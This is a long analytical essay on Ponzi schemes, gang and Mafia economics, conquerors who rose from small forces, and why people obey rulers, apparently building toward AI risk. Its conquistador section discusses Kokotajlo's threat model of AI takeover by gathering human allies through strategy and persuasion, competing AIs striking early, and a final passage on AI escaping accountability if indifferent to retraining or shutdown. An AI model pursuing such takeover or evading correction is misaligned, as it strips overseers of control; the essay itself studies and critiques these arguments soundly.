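In an invented example, clients give a fraudster $100 million and he promises them 10% a year. He leaves the money in a bank account that pays no interest. At the end of the first year the clients expect $10 million. Making that payment from the account every year would empty the account in ten years, so he finds $10 million in new deposits. But the new clients expect 10% too, so he needs $11 million the next year, and the amount keeps growing by 10% a year.

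| Year | New deposits needed ($ million) | Clients' balances on paper ($ million) | Share of balances the cash could repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 91% |
| 10 | 24 | 259 | 39% |
| 20 | 61 | 673 | 15% |
| 30 | 159 | 1,745 | 6% |

If clients leave their profits in the fund, he needs no new deposits, but the balances grow just as fast and his $100 million covers the same shrinking share of them. Anything he spends on himself reduces that share further.

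In 1920 Charles Ponzi promised investors 50% in 45 days. If investors keep reinvesting at that rate, the operator's debts grow more than 25-fold in a year, and Ponzi's scheme lasted about eight months. Madoff promised lower returns, which let his scheme last for decades. It collapsed when the 2008 financial crisis left clients short of cash. Most of them suspected nothing, but they asked to withdraw about $7 billion, roughly a ninth of what he supposedly held for them, and he had only a few hundred million dollars left. He confessed to his sons, who reported him, and he was sentenced to 150 years in prison.

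### What FTX's donations bought

Sam Bankman-Fried, a physics graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a genuine business as well as a fraud. In 2019 he founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that investors valued at $32 billion by January 2022. FTX was supposed to keep its customers' deposits safe, but it secretly lent billions of dollars of them to his own trading firm, which spent the money on risky investments, property and politics.

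Bankman-Fried became one of the largest donors in the 2022 American elections. Prosecutors later said he had used more than $100 million of customers' money for political donations, some of them made in colleagues' names. His wealth and his reputation for philanthropy got him meetings with regulators, and he testified to Congress about how to regulate the cryptocurrency industry. He had less success with voters. A group he funded spent more than $10 million supporting a candidate in a Democratic congressional primary in Oregon, who lost by a wide margin.

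In November 2022 a news report raised doubts about the trading firm's finances, and a rival exchange announced it would sell its holdings of a token FTX had issued. Customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion in three days. FTX didn't have the money and filed for bankruptcy nine days after the report. Many politicians promised to return his donations or give them to charity. Abandoning him did them almost no harm, whereas defending him would have been embarrassing. A jury convicted him a year later, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

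### Fraudsters who use AI

Madoff spent decades building a reputation, but a fraudster who impersonates a victim's relative or bank can exploit trust somebody else has earned. AI makes such impersonation easier. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which collects Americans' complaints about online crime, is the first edition with a section on AI. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) puts AI-related crime at 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, out of nearly $21 billion lost to all online crime. Criminals used AI to fake profiles, voices, identity documents and videos.

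That is about 4% of the losses. The average loss in complaints involving AI was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't prove that AI makes a given scam more lucrative, because investment scams, which tend to be expensive anyway, account for about 70% of the AI losses and only about 40% of the total. AI's true share is probably higher than 4%, since victims can report AI only if they noticed it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI also thinks the figures may be too low. Whatever the true share, the money goes to the people running the scams.

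### A drug gang's accounts

Organised criminals need colleagues as well as victims. *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances* (2000), by the economist Steven Levitt and the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh, examines how one gang paid its members, using four years of the gang's own records that Venkatesh had obtained. The gang sold crack cocaine in a poor part of Chicago and was one of about 100 branches of a larger organisation. In *Freakonomics* (2005), Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner give the branch's monthly accounts for the third of the four years.

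| Item | Dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Income from drug sales | 24,800 |
| Members' dues | 5,100 |
| Payments extorted from local businesses | 2,100 |
| Cost of drugs | −5,000 |
| Fee to the larger organisation | −5,000 |
| Weapons, hired fighters and other costs | −4,000 |
| Pay for three officers | −2,100 |
| Pay for about 50 foot soldiers | −7,400 |
| Left for the leader | 8,500 |

A foot soldier in the gang made about $150 a month, or $3.30 an hour, below the minimum wage. The leader, a college graduate, made more than 50 times as much, and the 20 or so men at the top of the larger organisation made about $500,000 a year each. Levitt and Venkatesh compare the gang to a tournament that people enter for the top prize. Members who stayed active for all four years had about a one in four chance of being killed.

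Somebody had the power to order others to risk their lives, but that power reached only a few blocks. Even the leader paid more for permission to operate than he paid his three officers combined.

### Schooling in the Mafia

Most foot soldiers stood on corners, where education is of little use. Campaniello, Gray and Mastrobuoni (2016), in *Returns to Education in Criminal Organizations*, looked at men higher up. They started from a Federal Bureau of Narcotics list of 712 members of the Italian-American Mafia, found 414 of them in the 1940 census, and could analyse 311. They compared these men with white male neighbours of similar age.

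The University of Essex's *Did going to College help Michael Corleone?* (2016) found that Mafia members had 7.8 years of schooling on average, about one year less than their neighbours. Anthony Accardo, who ran organised crime in Chicago for almost half a century, left school at 14 after his parents lied about his age. But within the Mafia, each extra year of schooling was associated with 7.5 to 8.5% more income, compared with 9 to 10% among the neighbours. The gain was largest, at 16% per year of schooling, for men who committed crimes that resemble a business, such as fraud and bookmaking.

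Mobsters presumably under-reported their incomes to the census. They reported 20% less than their neighbours, yet the homes they owned were worth about 10% more. This matters less than it might seem, because the researchers measured percentage differences. If every mobster reported half his income, a man who earned 8% more than another would still report 8% more. Selection is a bigger concern. The bureau compiled its list in 1960, so it omits anyone rivals had killed by then, and its agents were more likely to notice men with many connections. Schooling is also only a rough measure of intelligence, and the researchers can't separate the effect of what the men learned from that of the ability that kept them in school.

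In contrast, Campaniello and colleagues cite a study of 230 young people in Rio de Janeiro's drug gangs, which found that schooling made no detectable difference to pay, while each year of experience raised it by 5 to 10%.

### Contacts and impulsiveness

Morselli and Tremblay (2004) asked in *Délinquance, performance et capital social* what else separates successful criminals from unsuccessful ones. Interviewers asked 284 inmates of federal prisons in Quebec about their last three years of freedom, month by month. The analysis covers 156 of them, whose median criminal income was $52,000 a year. The inmates left out include 49 who had worked alone and typically made less than $1,000.

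Each inmate listed his useful criminal contacts and how well they knew each other. Three contacts who all know one another count as only one, because they share the same information and opportunities, while three strangers count as three, and the person who connects them can act as a broker. Among drug dealers and other traffickers, each additional contact counted this way went with about 22% more income, after allowing for how many deals they made. For thieves and robbers, the effect was small and might be due to chance.

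Impulsiveness showed the opposite pattern, with higher earnings among more impulsive thieves but no clear effect among traffickers. Thieves perhaps gain from seizing a chance that others would refuse. More impulsive traffickers benefited less from their networks. Social position therefore seems to matter most in crimes that depend on repeated deals. Morselli and Tremblay concede that success might also attract contacts. Everyone they interviewed had ended up in prison, so the sample leaves out the criminals who were best at avoiding it.

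### Trust without courts

Criminal networks also weaken over time because they lose members to prison, death and betrayal, and because nobody has the authority to settle disputes. A dealer who pays for cocaine and gets flour cannot sue. The sociologist Diego Gambetta argues in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) that the Mafia's main business is selling a substitute for the courts. A cattle breeder told Gambetta that when he deals with a butcher, each expects the other to cheat, so both pay a mafioso a percentage to guarantee the sale. Legitimate businesses can also be customers, since a mafioso will enforce a price-fixing agreement that no court would.

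The guarantor needs a reputation for violence, and his customers need a reason to believe that he won't rob them. In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), Gambetta describes some solutions. Criminals give each other evidence of their crimes, so that each can ruin the other. A mafioso can benefit from being obviously bad at business, because a client worries less that he will take over the firm. Weak dictators prefer mediocre deputies for a similar reason.

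These arrangements work best among relatives, neighbours and people who have been in prison together. They are hard to extend to thousands of strangers, which a government has to do.

### When criminals came to govern

Some armed groups have gone from robbing people to ruling them. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson explained why they might want to. Suppose a village can grow 100 sacks of grain a year. A roving band that takes all 100 will find little the next year, because the farmers will plant only what they can hide. A band that stays and takes 30 sacks every year has 120 after four years and can expect more. It also gains from driving off other bandits, because it can't tax what they steal. Olson called such a ruler a "stationary bandit". The villagers may prefer him to roving bandits, but he has this reason to take less only while he expects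 to stay.

Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra tested this idea in *On the Origins of the State* (2020), using the histories of 650 places in eastern Congo. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky and hard to hide. When its price rose sharply in 2000, armed groups settled at the mines, taxed the output and offered protection. Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose, armed groups set up taxes and administrations in the villages where miners spent their earnings.

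Charles Taylor, later president of Liberia, escaped from an American jail in 1985 while awaiting extradition for embezzlement. Libya trained and supported his men, and in December 1989 he invaded Liberia with a force of perhaps 150. The government was brutal and its army was falling apart. Taylor soon held most of the country, and sold its timber, rubber and diamonds to pay for the war. In 1997 he won the presidential election with 75% of the vote, partly because many Liberians feared that he would start fighting again if he lost.

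Pablo Escobar was much richer but failed. In 1982 the Colombian cocaine trafficker won a seat as an alternate member of Congress after paying for housing and football pitches in the slums of Medellín. The justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, denounced him, and a newspaper uncovered an old drug arrest. Escobar left politics in early 1984, and that April gunmen working for the traffickers murdered Lara. The government responded by extraditing traffickers to the United States, which Escobar fought with bombings, kidnappings and the murder of a presidential candidate. In 1991 a new constitution banned the extradition of Colombians, and he surrendered and was held in a prison built to his specifications. He escaped the following year when the government tried to move him. Police killed him in December 1993 with help from the United States and criminal rivals.

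Escobar therefore had enough power to force a state to change its policy, but not to replace it. Colombia still had an army, a press and officials who kept working after he had murdered their colleagues, whereas Taylor faced a government that was already collapsing. Most successful criminals never try to rule. They live off an economy that the state's police and courts keep going, and bribing a mayor is cheaper and safer than becoming one. A trafficker who openly claims authority also gives the government a reason to treat him as a military enemy.

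### Wealth without a name

Escobar's fame helped his enemies find him. Cryptocurrency has made it possible to get very rich while staying anonymous, which avoids that problem. Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto and whose identity is still disputed, probably holds about 1.1 million bitcoins, worth over $130 billion at the peak price of October 2025. Nakamoto stopped communicating in 2011 and has left nearly all of them untouched. Spending them would be difficult. All bitcoin transfers are public, so a large one would set off a worldwide search for the owner and might drive down the price.

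Ross Ulbricht made his fortune anonymously, and his attempts to use it went badly. From 2011 he ran Silk Road, an online market mainly for illegal drugs, under the name Dread Pirate Roberts. Prosecutors said he paid for the murders of several people he saw as threats, though they found no evidence that any took place. Ulbricht had no way to check whom he was hiring, and one of the supposed killers was an undercover agent. An investigator identified him through an early forum post linked to his personal email address. The FBI arrested him in a San Francisco library in October 2013 and seized about 144,000 bitcoins. He was serving a life sentence when President Trump pardoned him in January 2025, after a long campaign by supporters who knew him by his real name.

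A hacker had also stolen about 50,000 bitcoins from Silk Road in 2012, and Ulbricht could not easily report the theft to the police because the site was illegal. American agents found most of the bitcoins nine years later, when they were worth more than $3 billion, and the government kept them.

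## Conquerors and empire founders who began with little

Charles Taylor invaded Liberia with perhaps 150 men and soon held most of the country. A few others have risen to rule much of a continent, some starting with even fewer followers. Their careers are the best evidence for the claim that enough ability can overcome any lack of resources, so it matters what they actually started with and who supplied the rest.

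### How a band becomes an army

These careers usually began while a state or an alliance of tribes was collapsing. People needed protection, and nobody was strong enough to stop a newcomer from offering it. A leader with a few loyal companions won a fight and shared out what they had taken, which attracted more men. Some came from the side he had just beaten, since they had lost their leader and needed another, so he had a larger army for the next fight. The Taiping rebels grew in much this way.

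A hypothetical leader starts with 500 men. In each battle he defeats a force as large as his own, loses a tenth of his men and recruits half of the beaten force. His army grows by 40% with every victory, reaching about 14,500 men after ten victories and more than 400,000 after twenty. Surviving that long is hard. If a single defeat would finish him, his chance of winning ten battles in a row depends heavily on his chance of winning each one.

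| Chance of winning each battle | Chance of winning ten in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |

A leader who wins 80% of his battles is about 110 times as likely to win ten in a row as one who wins half, so a moderate advantage can make an enormous difference. But if 1,000 leaders have even chances in each battle, about one of them will win ten in a row by luck, and we will read about him because he won.

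### Genghis Khan

Genghis Khan, the most successful conqueror of all, lost badly at least twice and recovered. Born Temüjin, he grew up in poverty on the Mongolian steppe. When he was about nine, members of a rival people, the Tatars, poisoned his father, and his father's followers abandoned the family.

Temüjin had few men of his own at first, but he had rank and a claim on a strong patron. His father had been a chief, and his great-grandfather had led a Mongol confederation. His father had also sworn brotherhood with Toghrul, the ruler of the powerful Kereit people. When Temüjin married, he gave Toghrul a valuable sable coat from his bride's family and reminded him of the bond. After another people kidnapped his wife, Toghrul and a childhood friend, Jamukha, supplied most of the army that got her back.

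Jamukha later became a rival and defeated Temüjin in about 1187, after which Temüjin almost disappears from the record for a decade. In 1203 Toghrul turned on him too, and Temüjin retreated with a few thousand men at most. Within months he surprised the Kereit while they were feasting, beat them and distributed them among his own followers. In 1206 an assembly of the steppe peoples proclaimed him Genghis Khan.

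Part of Genghis Khan's skill was in how he distributed plunder and rank. Before attacking the Tatars in 1202, he forbade his men to plunder until they had won, and said he would divide the spoils afterwards. This gave ordinary soldiers a reliable share and made them depend on him instead of on their own nobles. When some of his relatives disobeyed, he confiscated their loot, and they deserted him. He also promoted former enemies, including Jebe, who had shot a horse from under him or one of his men and became one of his best generals. After 1206 he organised his people into units of a thousand, many of which mixed men from different defeated peoples so that they could not easily follow their old chiefs. But he had most of the captured Tatar men killed instead of absorbing them.

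### Zhu Yuanzhang

Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded China's Ming dynasty, had no such family connections. His parents were poor tenant farmers, and famine and disease killed them and his eldest brother in 1344, when he was 15 or 16. He entered a monastery that soon sent him out to beg. By then the Yuan dynasty, which Genghis Khan's grandson had founded, was struggling with floods, epidemics and quarrels at court. The Red Turban religious rebellion broke out in 1351, and Zhu joined a local branch the next year.

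Its commander, Guo Zixing, noticed his ability and married him to his foster daughter. According to the Ming histories, Zhu recruited 700 men from his home district in 1353, left most of them with Guo and set out with 24 companions. He took over a militia of about 3,000, used it in a night attack on a larger camp, and added some 20,000 of the defeated men to his army. Guo died in 1355 and his heir died in battle a few months later, which left Zhu in command. In 1356 he captured Nanjing, a major southern city.

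Zhu punished soldiers who looted, and he hired scholars to run the towns he captured, so he had taxes and grain when some rivals had only plunder. He was also lucky. The Yuan court had dismissed its ablest minister during a siege, and his army had broken up. Rebels farther north kept the remaining government forces away from Zhu for years.

Of Zhu's two most dangerous rivals in the south, Chen Youliang was a fisherman's son and Zhang Shicheng had smuggled salt. Zhu beat Chen in 1363 and Zhang in 1367, and became emperor in 1368. Since all three leading contenders had started near the bottom, the collapse of the old order explains how a poor man could become emperor, and Zhu's skill helps explain why it was him. Like Stalin, he later turned on the people who had helped him, and his purges killed tens of thousands, including many of his old generals.

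### Napoleon

Napoleon Bonaparte rose inside an existing army instead of building one from a band of companions. His family were minor Corsican nobles, and he needed proof of their nobility to get a royal scholarship to military school. He became an artillery officer at 16. More than half of the army's officers then left during the French Revolution, including many who ranked above him. In 1793 a Corsican politician who knew him got him command of the artillery at the siege of Toulon, where his plan drove out the British fleet. He became a general at 24, and in 1796 the government gave him command of an army of about 38,000 men in Italy.

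From then on Napoleon gained power much as Genghis Khan had. He paid his soldiers partly in silver instead of nearly worthless paper money, and sent so much plunder to Paris that the government could hardly dismiss him. But the politician Emmanuel Sieyès planned the coup that brought Napoleon to power in November 1799. Sieyès needed a general, and his first choice had died in battle that August. When hostile deputies shouted Napoleon down during the coup, his brother Lucien, who presided over their chamber, persuaded the soldiers outside to clear it.

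Napoleon was an extraordinary commander, but the Revolution had created the army he led and the vacancies that let him rise. With the same talent in the France of 1770, he would probably have retired as a colonel.

### Three expeditions as precedents for AI

Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque landed among strangers, whereas Temüjin and Zhu recruited among people whose language and quarrels they knew. That makes the three Europeans a closer parallel to an AI. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo drew this parallel in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. He was arguing against the view that an AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined.

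| Commander | European force | Position beforehand | Local allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 on landing, about 900 before the final siege | Minor noble and landowner in Cuba | Tlaxcala and other cities, with 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the end |
| Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | 168 | Former mayor of Panama, with a royal licence | Inca factions and subject peoples such as the Cañari |
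| Afonso in the Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Nobleman, and royal governor from 1509 | A Hindu corsair at Goa, foreign merchants at Malacca |

Cortés gathered allies as he marched inland, and in November 1519 he entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which had about 200,000 inhabitants. Its people drove him out the next summer with heavy losses, but he returned with a much larger coalition and took the city in August 1521. Pizarro invited the Inca emperor Atahualpa to a meeting in November 1532, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. Pizarro later killed Atahualpa and ruled through puppet rulers. Afonso wanted ports rather than empires, and seized several that controlled Indian Ocean trade.

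Kokotajlo accepts that European weapons helped, but thinks the advantage was modest. Aztecs could kill men in armour, gunpowder ran short, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He also doubts that one small corner of Europe produced three military geniuses at once, so he looks for an advantage that all three could have learned. He guesses that it was strategic and diplomatic cunning, gained from experience of earlier conquests.

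He adds that the three men knew little about their targets at first and often had to fight other Europeans. He concludes that an AI with human followers to fight for it might need only to be somewhat better than its opponents at strategy, persuasion and military software, rather than to have miraculous weapons. His later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. One reader's reply, which fits the arithmetic of the 500 men, was that once an advantage is big enough to start this process, how far it goes may depend more on how much there is to conquer than on the size of the advantage.

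*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* extends the comparison to several AIs at once. Some might act early because they expect stronger rivals to appear, much as Cortés hurried to sail before the governor of Cuba could replace him. The comparison assumes that humans have failed to give these AIs safe goals and that the AIs compete.

### Who did the fighting

*Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (Restall, 2003) disputes the story that a few Spaniards toppled an empire. According to the publisher's summary, native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. A Kirkus review of a later book by Restall reports his estimate that the force fighting the Aztecs had 200 native soldiers for every Spaniard and was four or five times as large as the Aztec army. On that estimate, Spaniards made up about 0.5% of the force. In *Native conquistadors*,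 the archaeologist David Carballo says that the Aztec empire could not have fallen without these native allies, above all the people of Tlaxcala.

Kokotajlo counts winning over the allies as the main proof of Cortés's cunning, so the disagreement is about who was using whom. Tlaxcala was an independent state surrounded by Aztec territory, and it had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent histories, several of which stress that Indigenous groups joined the Spaniards to achieve their own political goals. Restall now thinks that even the phrase "native allies" is misleading, because local leaders often started the alliances. Much like Stalin's colleagues, the Tlaxcalans backed a useful newcomer against a rival they feared more. They fared better than most who make that choice, since they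 kept special privileges under Spanish rule.

Restall, quoted by HistoryNet, seems too harsh in calling Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was incredibly lucky. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés with a much larger force. Cortés bribed some of the men, captured Narváez in a night attack and recruited most of his army. He also kept the Tlaxcalans on his side after the retreat from Tenochtitlan, in which he lost hundreds of Spaniards and at least a thousand Tlaxcalan warriors. A mediocre leader would probably have failed at one of these.

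### Steel, horses and ships

In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or died without their allies, but thinks they won and kept those allies through their technology. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés at first. They made peace after he had, by his own account, burned more than ten villages, while his crossbows, guns and horsemen kept them from doing him similar harm. On open ground, three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. Steel armour stopped most arrows, although Kokotajlo points out that many Spaniards exchanged theirs for Aztec cotton armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

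Townsend puts even more weight on ships. Seven arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521. After a defeat in which the Aztecs captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards, many of Cortés's allies left. In his account, they came back just after news of another ship carrying powder and crossbows. This counts against Kokotajlo's claim that Cortés won more or less without support from home. The king had not sent an army, but private adventurers kept coming, and the people of Mexico could see that more would come. Pizarro's partner likewise brought about 150 reinforcements to Peru within months of Atahualpa's capture, and Afonso had royal fleets.

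The thought experiment about 500 local warriors therefore doesn't isolate the effect of cunning, because they would have lacked both Cortés's diplomatic experience and any way to replace dead horses or buy more gunpowder.

Townsend also doubts the most famous example of Cortés's cunning. Cortés claimed to have arrested the emperor Moctezuma within a week or so of reaching the capital and to have ruled through him for months. But in all that time he told nobody outside Mexico about it, though he had men who could build a ship. He also had a legal reason to invent the story, since the Spanish king could annex lands only if they submitted willingly or he won them in a just war. If Moctezuma had submitted first, the later uprising counted as treason. Townsend thinks the arrest came in April 1520, when Narváez arrived and Cortés had little left to lose.

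She thinks a later expedition would have conquered the Aztecs if Cortés had failed. If so, his personal skill mattered less than Kokotajlo supposes, but that is no reason to worry less about AI, because the Aztecs would have had to defeat every expedition.

### Disease

Several readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor later that year. In Peru an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro's conquest began. Two of his sons then fought a civil war, and one of them, Atahualpa, had only just won it when Pizarro arrived.

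Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan and allied with Tlaxcala before the disease struck, and that it killed his allies too. He also pointed out that disease didn't help Afonso. For a time he qualified his claim that small forces can conquer large regions with "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories.

He should have kept it. Even if disease had killed nine-tenths of the Incas, they would still have outnumbered Pizarro's men by thousands to one, so the loss of numbers cannot explain the result. But the epidemic also killed the emperor and split the ruling family, which gave Pizarro enemies of Atahualpa to recruit. Afonso's success is fair evidence that Europeans could win without the help of disease, but he took ports, where his ships' guns were most useful. No European force of that size conquered a large inland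 empire in Asia or Africa in the sixteenth century.

### What the conquerors already knew

In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo tested his views by writing down predictions before he read William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of the conquests of Mexico and Peru. He had guessed that Pizarro learned from Cortés, and Prescott reports that the two men met. The Incas knew nothing of events in Mexico. Atahualpa's attendants walked into the ambush unarmed, which they might not have done if they had heard what happened to Moctezuma.

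Prescott is a weak check on some other points, because he largely accepted Cortés's version of events. Kokotajlo cites several months of Spanish rule before the smallpox epidemic as evidence that disease wasn't essential, but Townsend thinks Cortés invented that period of rule.

Experience was an advantage, though, so it is somewhat misleading to say that the conquerors started with little knowledge. Cortés knew little about Mexico, but Spaniards had been conquering Caribbean islands for more than 25 years, and two expeditions had already explored the Mexican coast. He also had a brilliant interpreter, Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Maya and the Aztecs' language, Nahuatl. Moctezuma's intelligence service counted Cortés's men and horses and followed his march in detail, but it could not tell him how many more Spaniards there were across the sea.

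### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo writes that the conquistadors' successes were not a few among many failed attempts. When someone asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. The list below is far from complete.

| Expedition | European force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | About 110 | The Maya killed about half of them, and he died of his wounds |
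| Afonso at Aden, 1513 | More than 1,000 | Scaling ladders broke and the assault failed |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 | Four men reached Mexico eight years later |
| Alvarado, Ecuador, 1534–35 | About 500 | Many people died crossing the Andes, and a rival paid him to leave |
| De Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | More than 600 | He and about half of his men died |
| Ruiz and Veloso, Cambodia, 1596–99 | Roughly 120 | They helped to install a king, then most of the Spaniards died in a massacre |

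Pedro de Alvarado had been one of Cortés's captains in Mexico, and Hernando de Soto had made his fortune with Pizarro in Peru. Both had the equipment and experience that Kokotajlo considers decisive. De Soto also seized local rulers, as Cortés and Pizarro had, but no chief in the region governed enough people for his capture to matter much. The Aztecs and Incas, by contrast, had already built systems for collecting tribute from millions of people, and a conqueror who captured the centre could take over those systems.

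A critic of Kokotajlo makes a similar point about the Maya, who were more fragmented than the Aztecs and resisted for much longer. The last independent Maya kingdom fell in 1697. In southern Chile, the Mapuche had no capital to capture either. Their leader in 1553, Lautaro, had learned about horses as the Spanish governor's servant. They killed the governor that year and stayed independent for another three centuries.

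Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of such expeditions and their outcomes, so there is no reliable success rate. Someone told a reader of Kokotajlo's talk that India had been conquered in 19 of 21 attempts, but this figure has no source. An estimate relevant to AI would also require deciding whether a string of failures followed by a conquest, as in Mexico, counts as several attempts or one.

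### Facing a united opponent

The conquerors' skill consisted largely of finding out who hated whom, offering the weaker side a victory, and keeping its support after a setback. This works only where the hatred already exists. After the Aztecs drove Cortés out in 1520, they sent envoys to their old enemy Tlaxcala, proposing that the two join forces and destroy him. He had lost his cannon, most of his horses and more than half his men. One of Tlaxcala's generals wanted to accept, but the other leaders refused. If they had agreed, Cortés would almost certainly have died there, however cunning he was.

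A large technical advantage can sometimes beat a coalition. In 1509 the Portuguese destroyed the combined fleet of Egypt, Gujarat and Calicut off Diu, in western India, though the governor of Diu supported the coalition only half-heartedly. In Peru, fewer than 200 Spaniards held Cuzco in 1536 against a rebel army of perhaps 100,000, but they had Indigenous troops on their side.

Napoleon's career shows that a coalition can defeat someone it knows to be the better general. Prussia stayed out while he beat Austria and Russia in 1805, and Austria stayed out while he beat Prussia and Russia over the next two years. In 1813, after he had lost most of his best army in Russia, all three fought him together, with Sweden as an ally and money from Britain. They agreed to retreat whenever Napoleon commanded in person and to attack his marshals instead. He beat them when they broke this rule at Dresden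 in August, but they defeated three of his marshals within about two weeks. In October they brought more than 300,000 men against his roughly 200,000 at Leipzig and defeated him.

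## Legitimacy, trust and accountability

After winning at Leipzig, the allies followed Napoleon into France and took Paris. On 4 April 1814 he told his marshals that he meant to march on the city. Marshal Ney replied that the army would not march. Napoleon said the army would obey him, and Ney answered that it would obey its generals. Napoleon abdicated within days. The next March he landed in the south of France with about 1,000 men. The king sent soldiers to stop him, but they joined him. So did Ney, who had promised the king that he would bring Napoleon back in an iron cage. Napoleon reached Paris within three weeks. He was no better a general than in 1814, but this time the soldiers obeyed him.

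### Why the many obey the few

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the philosopher David Hume found it surprising that a few people can govern so many, since "Force is always on the side of the governed". He concluded that government depends on opinion, meaning what people believe about their own interests and about who has a right to rule and to own property. Even a sultan who drives his unarmed subjects like animals, he argued, has to persuade his guards.

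Hume denied that fear could be the foundation of a ruler's power, because one man can physically overpower only a few others. A tyrant is frightening only because other people will carry out his threats. Hume also thought that people admire wisdom and virtue in a ruler, but that a wise man without a public position has little influence outside a narrow circle.

Legitimacy is people's belief that a ruler is entitled to their obedience. The sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (1922), asked why people hold this belief and described three kinds of authority. Traditional authority comes from custom, as with a hereditary king. Charismatic authority is the kind the Taiping prophet had over his followers. Legal authority comes from rules that attach powers to an office, so a tax inspector has it only until she leaves the job. Most rulers combine these, though Stalin's hold over provincial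 officials in the 1920s came mainly from his office.

In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt argued that power belongs to a group acting together, and that a person is "in power" only while the group lets them act in its name. She thought violence depends on weapons and can destroy power but not create it. In her view, even a regime that rules by torture needs secret police and informers who are willing to cooperate.

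### Obedience as a guess about other people

People also obey because they expect others to. Hume hinted at this when he wrote that a ruler's power may rest on "the presumed opinion of others".

Suppose a colonel has to choose a side during a coup. Being on the winning side is worth 10 to him, and being on the losing side is worth nothing. He also thinks the government is legitimate, so staying loyal is worth an extra c to him whoever wins. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining it is worth 10p and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − p) + c. He joins if p is greater than (10 + c)/20.

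| Extra value he puts on loyalty (c) | How likely success must look before he joins |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 50% |
| 2 | More than 60% |
| 5 | More than 75% |
| 8 | More than 90% |
| 10 or more | He never joins |

But the coup's chances depend on what the other officers do, and they are also guessing what he will do. The same officers, with the same opinions, could therefore all stay loyal or all rebel. If a convincing rumour raises everybody's estimate of the coup's chances from 40% to 65%, every officer whose c is below 3 changes sides, which may make the rumour true. On an ordinary day, these expectations favour the government. An official expects to lose his job if he alone refuses an order, so he obeys, and his colleagues see him obeying.

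In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drawing on about 300 hours of interviews with participants. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of the book, explains its argument. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said they had looked after themselves and their soldiers by joining the side that seemed likely to win, and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice. Other writers had treated a coup as a battle, which the more competent side wins, or as an election, in which officers back the side they prefer.

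According to Singh, coup plotters succeed by making their victory look certain. They seize the main broadcaster and announce that the rest of the army has already joined them, whether or not it has. Senior generals do this better than junior officers because they have the connections and rank to influence what other commanders hear. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his supporters spread the story that they were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters became unsure that anyone would obey an order to attack the parliament, so they called off the attack.

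Orbach accepts most of this but thinks Singh underrates ideology. Seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and his data leave out earlier coups in which beliefs about legitimacy mattered more. In July 1944, both the German officers who tried to kill Hitler and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while he was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, some senior officers leaned towards the rebels until the emperor, whom both sides regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush the revolt. The officers in both cases seem to have had a very high c. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through a mobile phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

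Legitimacy therefore helps a ruler in two ways. Some people obey because they believe the ruler is legitimate, and others obey because they expect those people to obey. A brilliant outsider has neither advantage and, to be obeyed, would have to change what many people expect of each other at about the same time.

### Trusting people who can be punished

People often give power to someone whose character they can't judge, because they can take it back or punish its misuse. Suppose a club's treasurer could steal $50,000, but would have an 80% chance of getting caught and would lose $200,000 in earnings if convicted. Stealing would cost her $160,000 on average, so the members can give her the chequebook without knowing whether she is honest. Similarly, directors and mayors can hold a lot of power over strangers because shareholders can sue a director and voters can dismiss a mayor.

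The threat of punishment is a poor way to hold an AI accountable. Nobody can fine a program that owns nothing or imprison one that runs in several data centres. Its operators can retrain it or switch it off, but that threat deters it only if it cares whether they do and expects them to notice what it did. In practice, people who want someone to answer for an AI's mistakes go to its owner.

### What an AI lacks

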